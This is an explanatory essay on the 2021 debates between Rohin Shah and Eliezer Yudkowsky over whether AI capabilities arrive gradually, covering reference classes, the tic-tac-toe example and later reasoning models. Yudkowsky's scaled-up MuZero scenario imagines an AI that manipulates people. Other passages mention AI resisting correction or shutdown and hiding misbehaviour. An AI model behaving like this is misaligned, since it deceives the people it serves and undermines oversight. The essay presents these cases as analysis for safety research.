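# Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI capabilities arrive gradually

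## The two men, the 2021 conversations and what "gradual" means

Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky are AI safety researchers who disagree about how AI systems will come to reason as widely as people do. Shah expects steady improvement in what AI systems already do. In a draft of 6 November 2021, included in the chat log *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he predicted that "the heuristics get less and less shallow in a gradual / smooth / continuous manner" until AI systems can make plans that change the world. He wrote that Yudkowsky expects a "sharper qualitative change".

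Both forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can reason across the range of fields that humans can. If Shah is right, developers will probably spend some time working with systems that are almost dangerous, and can learn from what goes wrong. If Yudkowsky is right, the systems they have studied may be a poor guide to how a dangerous one behaves.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works in familiar situations without working out consequences. A commuter who always leaves at half past seven, because the roads are usually clear then, relies on one. Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by forecasting their results, foreseeing obstacles and searching for ways round them. The same commuter does this on the day of a job interview: she checks for roadworks, looks up the trains in case the car won't start, and works back from the time of the appointment.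 (The moral theory called consequentialism is a separate matter.)

Shah gave a neater example in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview with a group that studies the future of AI. A computer searches through possible programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. Early on it finds programs that consist of rules: take the centre square if it is empty, complete a line if you have two in a row, block your opponent if he has two. Eventually it finds minimax, a procedure that plays out every possible continuation to the end and picks the move that does best against the best replies. Minimax needs no rule about the centre square, and it never loses. The example fits a little awkwardly with what Shah wrote two years later, because minimax is a different way of playing rather than a deeper version of the centre-square rule, and the search finds it all at once. But Shah did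 not expect AGI to contain anything so clean. He thought that if it came from something like current techniques, it would probably do some searching of its own, with a "mishmash" of heuristics inside that nobody could separate neatly into goals and intelligence.

The two men mostly discussed alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People have the same trouble getting one another to do what they intend. For example, a city that pays a contractor for each pothole filled may find that the contractor fills a hundred small holes and leaves the one that breaks axles.

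### The two researchers

Shah began a doctorate at UC Berkeley in 2014 and, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah* page, joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe AI was important. At CHAI he researched AI systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what that person wants. He then moved to DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. He also wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, in which he summarised new work and gave his opinion of it. In June 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described their team as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

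Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and says he was already writing in 2001 about how to give an AI system the right goals. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI would be able to improve its own abilities very quickly, as Yudkowsky believed. The posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Shah told AI Impacts that his view was much closer to Hanson's than to MIRI's on the related question of whether intelligence has one crisp general form or is a collection of methods for particular tasks.

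### The record

In the autumn of 2021 MIRI set up channels on Discord, a chat service, where its staff argued with outside researchers, and it then published the transcripts. In a note to the first transcript, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors wrote that they had fixed typos and a few confusing sentences and otherwise changed as little as they could. MIRI calls the transcripts deliberately raw. People type late at night, break off to sleep, and find out hours later that they have been using a word in two senses. A single line from the chat is therefore weak evidence of anyone's settled view. Shah's newsletter opinion deserves more weight because he composed it, sent it out for checking and later published it.

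From 24 to 28 September, Shah argued with Rob Bensinger of MIRI about whether the history of other technologies is any guide to AI. Their exchange appears in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion log by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Yudkowsky did not answer Shah directly in those days. He put a "+1" against some of Bensinger's messages, including two replies to Shah, which is good evidence that he agreed with the gist, but not that he would have argued it the same way. On the 28th Jaan Tallinn, another participant, summarised the wider debate in his own words as one between "catastrophists", who think evolution "stumbled upon the core of general reasoning" in human ancestors, and "gradualists", who think human brains merely became good enough to accumulate culture.

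The direct conversation began on 6 November, when Shah emailed Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo a summary of their September debate, along with his own opinion, and asked them to check that he had not misrepresented them. Yudkowsky objected to several phrases, starting with "main argument", and later that day he and Shah moved the discussion to Discord. They talked again on 7 and 13 November. The finished summary went out in January 2022 as issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, and MIRI published the chat log around the end of February.

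Most of the November log is about alignment. The two men spend hours on whether a powerful system would let people correct it or shut it down, and on whether goals that it learned in safe settings would hold in dangerous ones. Gradualness matters in three places:

- the newsletter opinion of 6 November;
- a scenario from the same day, in which Yudkowsky imagined a greatly enlarged version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, and supposed that long training "took its planning abilities over a threshold";
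- an argument on 13 November over whether a model that learns only from text would ever reach the "deep patterns" behind scientific thinking.

Shah replied that he was not sure something like the MuZero story would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, but he thought it would happen eventually. He did not consider the timing much of a crux, meaning a point that would change someone's wider view if they changed their mind about it.

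Shah used the words "sharper qualitative change" to describe Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky never quite confirmed them. He saw the draft and corrected other parts of it. In the chat he quoted the whole passage but responded only to the neighbouring remark about narrow AI helping with alignment research. Still, the description fits what he had written to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on 29 September. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, he called himself "the one who thinks GPT-3 isn't on a smooth continuum with AGI". GPT-3 was OpenAI's large text model of 2020.

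### Gradual, slow and discontinuous

Researchers often call views like Shah's "slow takeoff", where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Shah used the phrase himself when he spoke to AI Impacts, but stressed that takeoff was "not necessarily slow in calendar time" and that "gradual" was closer to what he meant. He had in mind a system at twice human ability, then one at three times, then one at four. He was worried about a world that instead has a system at twice human ability for a few months, until someone suddenly deploys one at 10,000 times.

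Under this definition, progress is continuous, or gradual, when each system is only somewhat more capable than the best one before it. A discontinuity is a jump far larger than one would expect from the preceding trend. Shah allowed that gradual progress could happen in more than one way. A single system might keep learning, or it might design a successor that starts out weaker, learns faster and overtakes it.

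A little arithmetic shows how quick a gradual climb could be. Suppose each new system is one and a half times as capable as the last. Getting from 2 to 10,000 times human level then takes about 21 steps, because 1.5 to the power of 21 is close to 5,000. If a new system arrives every year, the climb lasts two decades. If one arrives every week, it lasts five months, and no single step is any bigger. (The multiples are only illustrative. Shah did not propose a scale on which to measure "3X human".)

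When Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, summarized Shah's view as a takeoff with "enough time for us to correct things", he agreed. But a five-month climb would meet his definition of gradual and might still leave developers with very little time to correct anything. For his view to hold, capabilities must advance slowly as well as in small steps.

Christiano defines slow takeoff by economic growth. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be much faster than growth today. Christiano's test and Shah's can also give different results. Yudkowsky thinks that regulators may keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market for years, so AI could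 improve in small steps while output barely grew.

Yudkowsky's more basic complaint about smooth curves is that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once somebody knows which quantity to plot, but not look gradual at the time on any measure people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A third-tier journal publishes a paper about gains on some benchmark in the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

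On that account, Yudkowsky could accept Shah's smooth curve and still expect a shock. According to Astral Codex Ten, though, he does not accept it, and expects a break at the fundamental level as well. Shah's multiples describe how much a system can do, while the change he says Yudkowsky expects is in how the system does it, from piling up heuristics to planning. The multiples might not reveal that change, so smooth benchmark scores are clearer evidence for Shah's view than against Yudkowsky's.

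### What both accept

Shah opened his newsletter opinion by saying he was in "violent agreement" with much of Yudkowsky's case. He accepts that plans with a very large effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning, that this reasoning is a major source of danger, and that people will eventually build AI systems that produce such plans.

Shah summarises Yudkowsky's argument for the first of these claims roughly as follows. An ambitious plan goes wrong very quickly unless the planner forecasts what might happen, considers the possible obstacles and looks for ways around them. Long lists of shallow heuristics, which is how the summary describes the deep learning systems of the time, are unlikely to be enough. Yudkowsky's standard for "ambitious" is the pivotal act, his term for an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. In MIRI's account of his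 debate with Ngo, he holds that every pivotal act likely to work needs a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Shah told Ngo on 7 November, when discussing his own proposals, that he broadly agreed with Yudkowsky about the need for consequentialism, and that he planned for it "to be aimed at good ends".

Shah then gives three reasons for being more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Partial safety measures might raise the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, and might hold for long enough. The reasoning might end up with a good enough goal without much effort from anyone. And people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects. He doesn't include gradualness among these reasons but raises it in the next paragraph, where he says he wishes the debate had focused more on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research. He considers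 this question a major crux and traces his hopes for partial measures to his intuition about it.

If heuristics deepen bit by bit, there should be a period when AI systems are good enough to help with the research but too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky does not believe there will be such a period. In his reply to the draft, he wrote that an AI system good enough to improve on human alignment research would be dangerous whatever its design, because the work itself is "lethally powerful". Ngo objected to the word "narrow", saying he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency. By the time the Alignment Newsletter came out, Shah had changed "narrow AI" to "non-scary AI" but had left the sentence about gradual progress unchanged.

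## Shah's reasons for expecting continuous progress

Shah expects continuous progress because sudden large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and he knows of nothing about general intelligence that should make it an exception. He defended the first reason against Rob Bensinger in September 2021. He gave the second at least as early as his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, and by the end of the argument with Bensinger he thought most of their disagreement was about it.

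### The starting estimate

Shah used earlier technologies as a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how likely a new case is to go a certain way. Suppose, he said, that 1 in 20 of them brought a discontinuous jump in something people care about, or an immediate large impact on the world. Someone who knows nothing more should then give the next technology about a 5% chance of doing the same, and should move away from 5% only for a specific reason. The 1 in 20 was an example rather than a count, but Shah went on to apply it to AI, saying that he started from about 5% and saw no detail that should change it much.

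He compared this with guessing whether Alice, a stranger with a home in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in it. Shah would put the probability below 10%, and would bet at ten to one against people who know no more about her than he does. He would raise his estimate modestly if he learned that she loves Halloween, and a lot if he learned that she runs a haunted house every year. Without such evidence, he can only point to all the people he has met who don't keep fake skeletons, but he thinks that is enough to bet on.

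Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from a 5% chance of a jump. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and the rule multiplies those odds by how many times as likely the new evidence is if a jump is coming than if it isn't. Reaching 50%, or even odds, takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if a jump is coming. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, takes evidence that is 171 times as likely (9 times 19). Two independent clues that are each 13 times as likely would nearly be enough, because together they multiply the odds by 169.

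### Bensinger's objections

Bensinger accepted that one could argue this way, but thought that the history of other inventions should count for almost nothing. He asked Shah to imagine that in 1800 an alien warns humanity that totally new physics will one day allow a bomb able to destroy at least a city, and to consider how likely the same bomb would be to destroy the Earth. Bensinger argued that records of how fast ships and buildings have grown are no help, because the answer depends on how the bomb works, not on what people find impressive. He granted that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but saw no law of nature that would make it unimpressive compared with the AI systems before it.

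Shah replied that there could be a common cause that nobody has identified. If, in field after field, new discoveries rarely have a large immediate effect, there is probably some reason, and without further information one should expect that reason to continue to apply. A doctor who has seen a drug work in 19 patients out of 20 expects it to work in the next one, even if she has no idea how it works. Shah agreed that "totally new physics" was the kind of detail that should move someone away from 5%, but he knew of nothing like it for AI. Nobody expected anything special the first time conventional bombs grew big enough to demolish a football stadium, and he asked why anyone should expect it when AI systems reach human level.

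Bensinger answered that he was appealing to something familiar, not to mysterious physics. Humans can do biochemistry and particle physics, though neither existed in the environment in which they evolved, and he said AGI would be able to do the same. Once you know that you are building something like a new human, he argued, it does not matter how often technologies in general take over the world. Similarly, a shopper in a bookstore does not worry that it may lack the book she wants just because most stores sell no books. Yudkowsky gave a "+1" to both this argument and the bomb argument.

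But the shopper knows she is in a bookstore, and Shah doubted that AI researchers know anything comparable. He saw no reason to think the human brain is different in kind from, say, a convolutional network, a type of neural network used mostly to recognise images. If the two differ only in degree, then existing AI systems belong in the reference class alongside humans, and none of them has taken over the world. Paul Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on the same point on 29 September, asking why he readily grouped natural selection, humans and AGI together but left out modern AI and chimpanzees.

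Shah and Bensinger ended closer together than they began. On the 28th, Bensinger allowed that current systems might be basically scaled-down humans, in which case his comparison to a bomb would be a bad one. If the comparison held, he still thought the history of technology would not be very useful. Shah agreed, and said the most important question was whether AGI involves anything like totally new physics. He guessed that it does not, especially if it comes soon. The reference class therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it did at the start. It is some evidence that such breaks are uncommon, but it can't settle whether AGI is one of them.

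Yudkowsky joined in about two hours later and attacked gradualism in general rather than taking up Shah's question. He argued that if abilities were spread smoothly, Apple should have found a successor 90% as good as Steve Jobs. It could not, he said, even with billions of people in the world, and there will be far fewer AGI projects. When Richard Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was going by what an acquaintance had told him. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replied that such gaps are to be expected from ordinary statistics, because hardly anyone is near the top on several partly independent traits at once. Shulman's answer seems right, and in any case the scarcity of people like Jobs is weak evidence about how quickly a technology improves from one version to the next.

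Yudkowsky added on 1 October that he did not rely much on base rates. He thought AGIs were mostly like AGIs, and not much like humans or aircraft manufacturing. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that if he gave a jump more than a 5% chance because it depended on unknown facts about one domain, he did not see how to avoid giving 5% to a huge number of startups that say they are about to revolutionise their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many such companies working on physical technology, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to what it promised. This is a good reason to start with a low probability of a jump, as Shah does, and to ask what makes general intelligence different.

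### How often technologies have jumped

By April 2020, Grace (2020) reported, AI Impacts researchers had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate on some measure. Five more each brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. AI Impacts' *cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern and the first transatlantic telegraph among the ten, and counts 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Because the researchers had picked trends that they thought might contain large jumps, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* treats the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

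The study measured each jump by how many years early the progress came, which makes its results hard to apply to AI. If ships get 1% longer every year, a ship twice as long as any before it is 70 years early. But if an AI capability doubles every year, a system twice as good as last year's is on time. At that pace, the leap that Shah told AI Impacts would worry him, from 2 to 10,000 times human level, is only about 12 years of progress, which the study would class as moderate. So even if hundred-year jumps are very rare, a field that moves this fast could have a disastrous jump of far fewer than a hundred years.

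Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, had done a rougher count in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He looked at 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had plausibly had a big discontinuity. After MIRI published the September log, he commented that this was much higher than the 5% that participants kept mentioning. Starting from 24%, evidence need only be about 3 times as likely if a discontinuity is coming as if it isn't to raise the probability to 50%, and 29 times as likely to raise it to 90%.

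Shah thought 24% was a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. But he and Bensinger had been discussing a jump specifically around human level, and a far larger one than most of Sempere's. If the 24% were spread evenly over five stages of development, each stage would get about 5%. People had also been working on AI for sixty years, and had presumably found many of the easy improvements. Above all, nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump. He suspected that people could have foreseen the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. Together, these reasons would put him well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that he was wrong.

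He also went through the 12 cases, warning that he knew little about most of them. He accepted printing and probably aluminium, thought rockets sounded relevant, and agreed that the atomic bomb was a real jump with a huge impact. If only those four cases survive, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. He doubted others. The Wright brothers' aircraft went from no flight to flight but changed little that people cared about at the time. The use of petroleum shot up, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, so he would check whether people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances. He thought radio looked like fast progress driven by frequent inventions, but he had some sympathy with critics who thought AI Impacts had chosen the curve that made it look smooth, and he said he would not have picked that curve in advance. Yudkowsky's complaint about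 curves drawn in retrospect therefore applies, to some extent, to the data Shah was using.

The printing press also suggests what Shah's unknown common cause might be. By Shah's reading of the AI Impacts data, Europeans were producing around 50,000 manuscripts a year when the press appeared, which took roughly 25,000 person-years of labour. He presumed that very little of that labour went into finding a better way to copy books, so a large improvement remained to be found. Where many people compete to improve something, they find the easy improvements early and the remaining ones are small. This partly answers Bensinger, because it explains why first versions are often weak without needing a law of physics that makes them so. The explanation works less well if everyone is improving the same method and a different method would be better, since scribes could have competed for centuries to write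 faster without inventing movable type.

### Many heuristics or one algorithm

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* follows the same two steps. It puts the default chance of a jump quite low, then reviews arguments that AGI is different from other technologies and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". Shah finds them uncompelling because of his view of what intelligence is.

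Shah leaned towards Hanson's picture of intelligence as many heuristics, each suited to its own task. When he spoke to AI Impacts, he associated MIRI with the alternative view that there is an ideal form of intelligence that somebody could in principle discover, write down as code and run. Hanson's picture suggests more gradual progress, because a large collection of heuristics takes time to build up, while somebody can find a single algorithm suddenly. Shah expected an AI system to become general mainly by training on a very wide range of tasks, so developers would not need to find a separate trick for handling unfamiliar ones. He had read the arguments for the other side without being persuaded, and he called the disagreement very deep and predicted that conversations would not help much.

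His tic-tac-toe example is a good test of this view, because on its face it goes the other way: the search seems to jump from rules of thumb to a single ideal algorithm, minimax. But minimax looks ahead to the end of the game, and a program can also look only part of the way. Counting each turn by either player as one move, this is what it gains as it looks further:

| Moves ahead | What the program can now see |
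|---|---|
| 1 | It can complete a line and win |
| 2 | The opponent will complete a line unless it blocks |
| 3 | It can make two threats at once, and the opponent can block only one |
| 4 | The opponent is about to do the same to it |
| 6 | If the opponent opens in a corner, any reply except the centre loses |

The first two rows are rules from Shah's own list, and the last shows why taking the centre is a good rule. In this game, the heuristics are the results of short searches that somebody has already done. A program that looks one move ahead plays no better than one with the rule "complete your line if you can". A program can therefore gain look-ahead without suddenly playing much better, and its look-ahead can then improve in steps.

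The steps could still go by very fast. Once a tic-tac-toe program can look one move ahead, a programmer may need to change only one number to make it look nine ahead, and a computer can quickly check the 362,880 or fewer orders in which the nine squares can be filled. In chess, a player has around thirty legal moves in a typical position, so each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the computing power needed by about thirty. Real-world planning is presumably more like chess than like tic-tac-toe. A chess program also can't search to the end of most games, so it still needs heuristics for judging unfinished positions, such as counting pieces. The result is close to the mixture of search and heuristics that Shah expected in AGI.

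The example also gives Yudkowsky's side some support. The rule about the centre square is useless in chess, whereas look-ahead works in any game of this kind whose rules the program knows. A chart of tic-tac-toe results would not show that gain in breadth. Shah accepted that a new mechanism might appear. If AGI came within two decades from something like current techniques, he thought it 60 to 70% likely that training would produce a system that does its own searching, because the training method, gradient descent, is too slow and simple to do all the work itself. He often compared this to human evolution, which he said could not produce very good replicators from heuristics alone and had to produce creatures that plan. His case for continuous progress therefore requires the new mechanism to be weak at first, or to work only on some problems. Tic-tac-toe and chess show that this can happen,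 but not that it will happen in an AI system that learns to plan across many fields.

### From the newsletter to Google DeepMind

Shah gave his opinion on gradualness in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), next to his summary of a separate debate about takeoff between Yudkowsky and Christiano. He listed the ideas behind each side and wrote that they seemed "quite compatible" to him. He believed all of them to at least some degree.

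One idea on the discontinuous side was that a smooth increase in inputs can produce a sudden change in outputs. For example, a lump of fissile material stays inert for a long time as more is added, then explodes. Another was that a machine with twenty necessary parts may do nothing useful until someone fits the twentieth. A third was that an AI system that could hide only 95% of its misbehaviour might not misbehave at all until it could hide everything. The list on the continuous side included the idea that effort makes progress smoother, so semiconductors should improve more smoothly than machine translation, and machine translation more smoothly than coding assistants, which few people were then working on. Accepting both lists is a bigger concession than it sounds, because it means accepting that jumps sometimes happen. Shah had already made this point in his reply to Sempere, where he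 noted that language models learn arithmetic quite suddenly. His forecast is about general capability, which may rise smoothly even when particular skills appear all at once.

By April 2025, gradual progress had become a working assumption at Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how the company might prevent severe harm from AGI, assumes "approximate continuity". This means roughly that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. Shah was the first of thirty authors, so the paper is evidence of what a team was willing to plan around as well as of his own opinion. Shah and his coauthors think that if AI went in one step from the chatbots of the time to a system that could replace all human economic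 activity, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. "Luckily, AI progress does not appear to be this discontinuous," they write. The assumption lets them test their methods as capabilities grow, and prepare for the next several increases in scale instead of for a system of unlimited ability.

This is more careful than the 2021 forecast. It describes how capability responds to inputs and doesn't limit how fast either may rise over time. The inputs have grown very quickly. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have doubled the effectiveness of that computing power every eight months. Together, those rates multiply to about elevenfold a year. They also think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop. Progress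 could meet their definition throughout such a loop, even though the loop would leave very little calendar time to react.

Their assumption also depends on developers sticking with current methods, and here the paper comes nearest to Yudkowsky's position. Nate Soares of MIRI said in October 2021 that Christiano's side thought researchers already had basically all the fundamental insights they needed for AGI, while Yudkowsky's side thought large ones were missing and that things would go quickly once someone found them. Shah and colleagues argue that current methods will probably stay dominant. Companies have spent enormous sums on hardware suited to them, engineers have trained in them, and while they keep working there is less reason to pay for anything else. Shah and colleagues admit that the rising cost also makes a cheaper alternative more attractive. They know of no rival that comes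 close, but say this is not decisive, because science has changed direction many times. If a rival method improved over several years, developers would probably notice it. But a survey of rival methods would not reveal the kind of insight Yudkowsky expects, because nobody has had it yet.

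## Yudkowsky's case for a threshold, and the record since 2021

Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence depends on several parts that achieve little until they work together. On 5 November 2021 he told Karnofsky that there is a "central thing to general intelligence", which starts working once enough of the pieces are in place. MIRI published the remark in February 2022, in a log by Christiano and Yudkowsky. He pictured someone adding a gear to a machine, rather than turning a dial up by 50% each year and getting results 50% faster. People might still have to push the machine along at first, but at some point its gains would build on one another quickly.

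### The scaled-up MuZero

The next day he gave Shah an example based on MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves, then uses those predictions to search ahead for a good plan. In their log, he imagines developers training a similar system on every video game, all the text and images they can find, randomly generated puzzles, and simple physical tasks with robots and webcams. While they are still arguing about whether to let it trade stocks, they keep finding ways to get better results from it with less computing power.

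Then several abilities mature together. Long practice at games takes the system's planning over a threshold, and working on so many kinds of problems does the same for its ability to combine what it knows into a consistent whole. From hundreds of terabytes of web text, it has also learned a lot about people, whom Yudkowsky calls the "Things That Generate Text". It can now work out that people play a part in some of the problems it is trying to solve, and it makes new plans that depend on influencing them. The developers find out when it starts talking to people and trying to manipulate them.

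Nobody in this story has to train the system to manipulate people. A good plan in Super Mario Bros. takes account of the Goombas, enemies that walk towards the player, and a good plan in the war game StarCraft takes account of what the opponent will do. Yudkowsky regards planning around people as more of the same, except that people are far more complicated and make plans of their own. But this comparison could equally support Shah, since a system might plan around people badly for a long time before doing it well. Yudkowsky assumes the thresholds in the story rather than arguing for them there, and his evidence for them comes mostly from human evolution.

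### Chimpanzees, humans and cheetahs

According to Astral Codex Ten, a chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. In a September 2021 log with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, and it selected human ancestors for things like chipping flint and outwitting one another, yet their descendants can build a nuclear power station. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring competence in many fields at once.

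Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, and whose sales leap when it opens one. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find such improvements early. Yudkowsky accepted that this should make the curve for AI look somewhat different, but complained that Christiano had only shown that AI might differ from evolution, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress. The complaint is fair, but Christiano's answer still weakens the comparison with evolution a good deal, because it explains the human jump by something that does not apply to AI.

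Yudkowsky also argued that general intelligence may not become profitable until late. Humans could not outpace cheetahs until they could build vehicles, so an investor who cared about speed would have backed cheetahs almost to the end. AGI could likewise come from a line of research that looks unprofitable and attracts little money. Much of Christiano's view depends on the opposite, and so far he has been right. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. The most general systems are now among the best funded. Yudkowsky could still reply that AGI will come from a different line of research.

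Shah took no part in this argument. In the February 2022 log, he comments only on EfficientZero, a game-playing program, and on how DeepMind works, so the case against the chimpanzee comparison is Christiano's.

### What a model must learn to write about science

On 13 November 2021, Yudkowsky and Shah discussed whether a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "4,817 times 362 is". It cannot have memorised every such product, so it must do something equivalent to multiplication to get them right reliably. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to science. A physicist writing about a puzzling result has thought of several hypotheses, noticed where each one fails and adjusted it. If she is working on the orbits of planets and nobody has invented calculus, she may have to invent it. A model that could predict her text well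 enough would have to do this work internally. Yudkowsky said it would have to find the "deep patterns" behind the text.

Yudkowsky thought this inner process would have goals, because people doing science start with the goal of finding a theory that predicts the data and work backwards to what they need for it. Shah agreed that an AGI trained on text would be doing something similar.

They disagreed about whether training would ever get that far. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, each of which should improve its predictions slightly. Yudkowsky could see how people had reached science by small steps: mammals reason about space, early humans chipped handaxes, children play with Lego, and each skill is useful before the next one arrives. But he saw no similar path for a network that learns only from text written by people who have already taken those steps. Shah answered that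 GPT-3 already seemed to show a progression of increasingly complicated machinery. Yudkowsky said that with 175 billion adjustable numbers, the network might have contained something close to the right machinery from the start, though he was not confident of this.

The second half of Yudkowsky's argument can fail even if the first half holds. If text training does produce a model that can do science, that would count against his forecast, but the first half would still imply that the model has acquired the kind of goal-directed machinery he worries about.

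### The forecast of 13 November 2021

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Yudkowsky predicted that "unelaborated giant transformer stacks trained on massive online text corpuses" would "fail to learn smart-human-level engineering reasoning before the world ends". He was less definite about a GPT-5 also trained on human ratings of its answers, saying only that it was not clear to him that such a model would ever find the deep patterns. He expected an imaginary successor to MuZero, which he called Living Zero, to find them first.

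He made an exception for fairly small changes in architecture that might turn the system into something other than a stack of transformers, even if its makers still called it GPT-5. In that case "bets might be off", and he expected the new system to bring the dangers of Living Zero.

In the log with Ngo, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on it at OpenAI, and he took those views to be close to Christiano's. But he doubted that simply making the same kind of model larger would bring it to human level.

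Shah thought that text training would eventually reach the deep patterns. He would have been surprised if nobody could find a fairly simple text-only method, such as training a model to imitate a person reasoning well. He also expected researchers to work out adaptive computation, which lets a network use more computation on harder problems. A plain transformer uses the same amount for each word it produces, however hard the question.

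He was less hopeful about the scheme they had been discussing, in which two copies of a model debate a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the developers train the model on the verdicts. Shah called the simplest version "stupidly inefficient" and agreed that it could not compete with something like Living Zero if the agents had only seen text.

### What happened to the text models

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller account of how it trained its R1 models. DeepSeek started with a large transformer already trained on text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers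 a computer could check. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek provided no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, and its accuracy on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This is close to what Shah expected, though it came about differently. A model that can write notes to itself and read them back can adapt its computation to the problem without a new architecture, using a hundred words on an easy problem and ten thousand on a hard one. But imitating good human reasoning accounted for only part of the improvement, and most of the gain in R1-Zero came from rewarding correct results.

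By 2026 such systems could do much of what Yudkowsky had doubted they could. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models could work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem when people supplied only the goal. Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still had large gaps. Results in mathematics went further. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. That is a fair match for Yudkowsky's example of inventing calculus because a problem requires it. In December a LessWrong analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems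 as resolved within six months.

These developments don't contradict the wording of Yudkowsky's forecast. Reasoning models are not "unelaborated" stacks that have learned only from online text, and nobody has shown that such a stack would have reached the same level. He can also point out that developers added learning from success and failure at tasks, which MuZero had and GPT-3 lacked. But he expected the advance to come from a system like Living Zero while text models lagged behind, and text models made it first. In one of his scenarios, people tinker with descendants of GPT-4 and never get written reasoning that leads to an interesting design. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would become.

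Shah's predictions were more accurate, but he too underestimated training on text. He expected it to work eventually but doubted that it would be competitive without help from elsewhere.

Whether the exception applies depends on how one reads it. Yudkowsky spoke of changes to the architecture, and DeepSeek mainly changed the training. But he objected to networks that pass information once through a fixed stack of layers, and a model that takes its own notes as input doesn't work that way. The leading companies also keep most details of their designs secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether the models of 2026 are still plain transformers. If they aren't, his forecast is untested, and his warning that they will share Living Zero's dangers applies to them.

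### Something is always continuous

The success of text models does not show that progress was smooth. Yudkowsky's complaint about curves drawn in retrospect applies here too. He told Christiano in September 2021 that some step in a process is always continuous, and gave examples. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction, their pile was almost ready but produced very little power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained little new technology and still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

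In the same conversation, Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent on plain stacks of transformers follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, though he said this did not apply to a system like MuZero. Smooth progress in language models since then is weaker evidence against his view than it looks, because he partly expected it.

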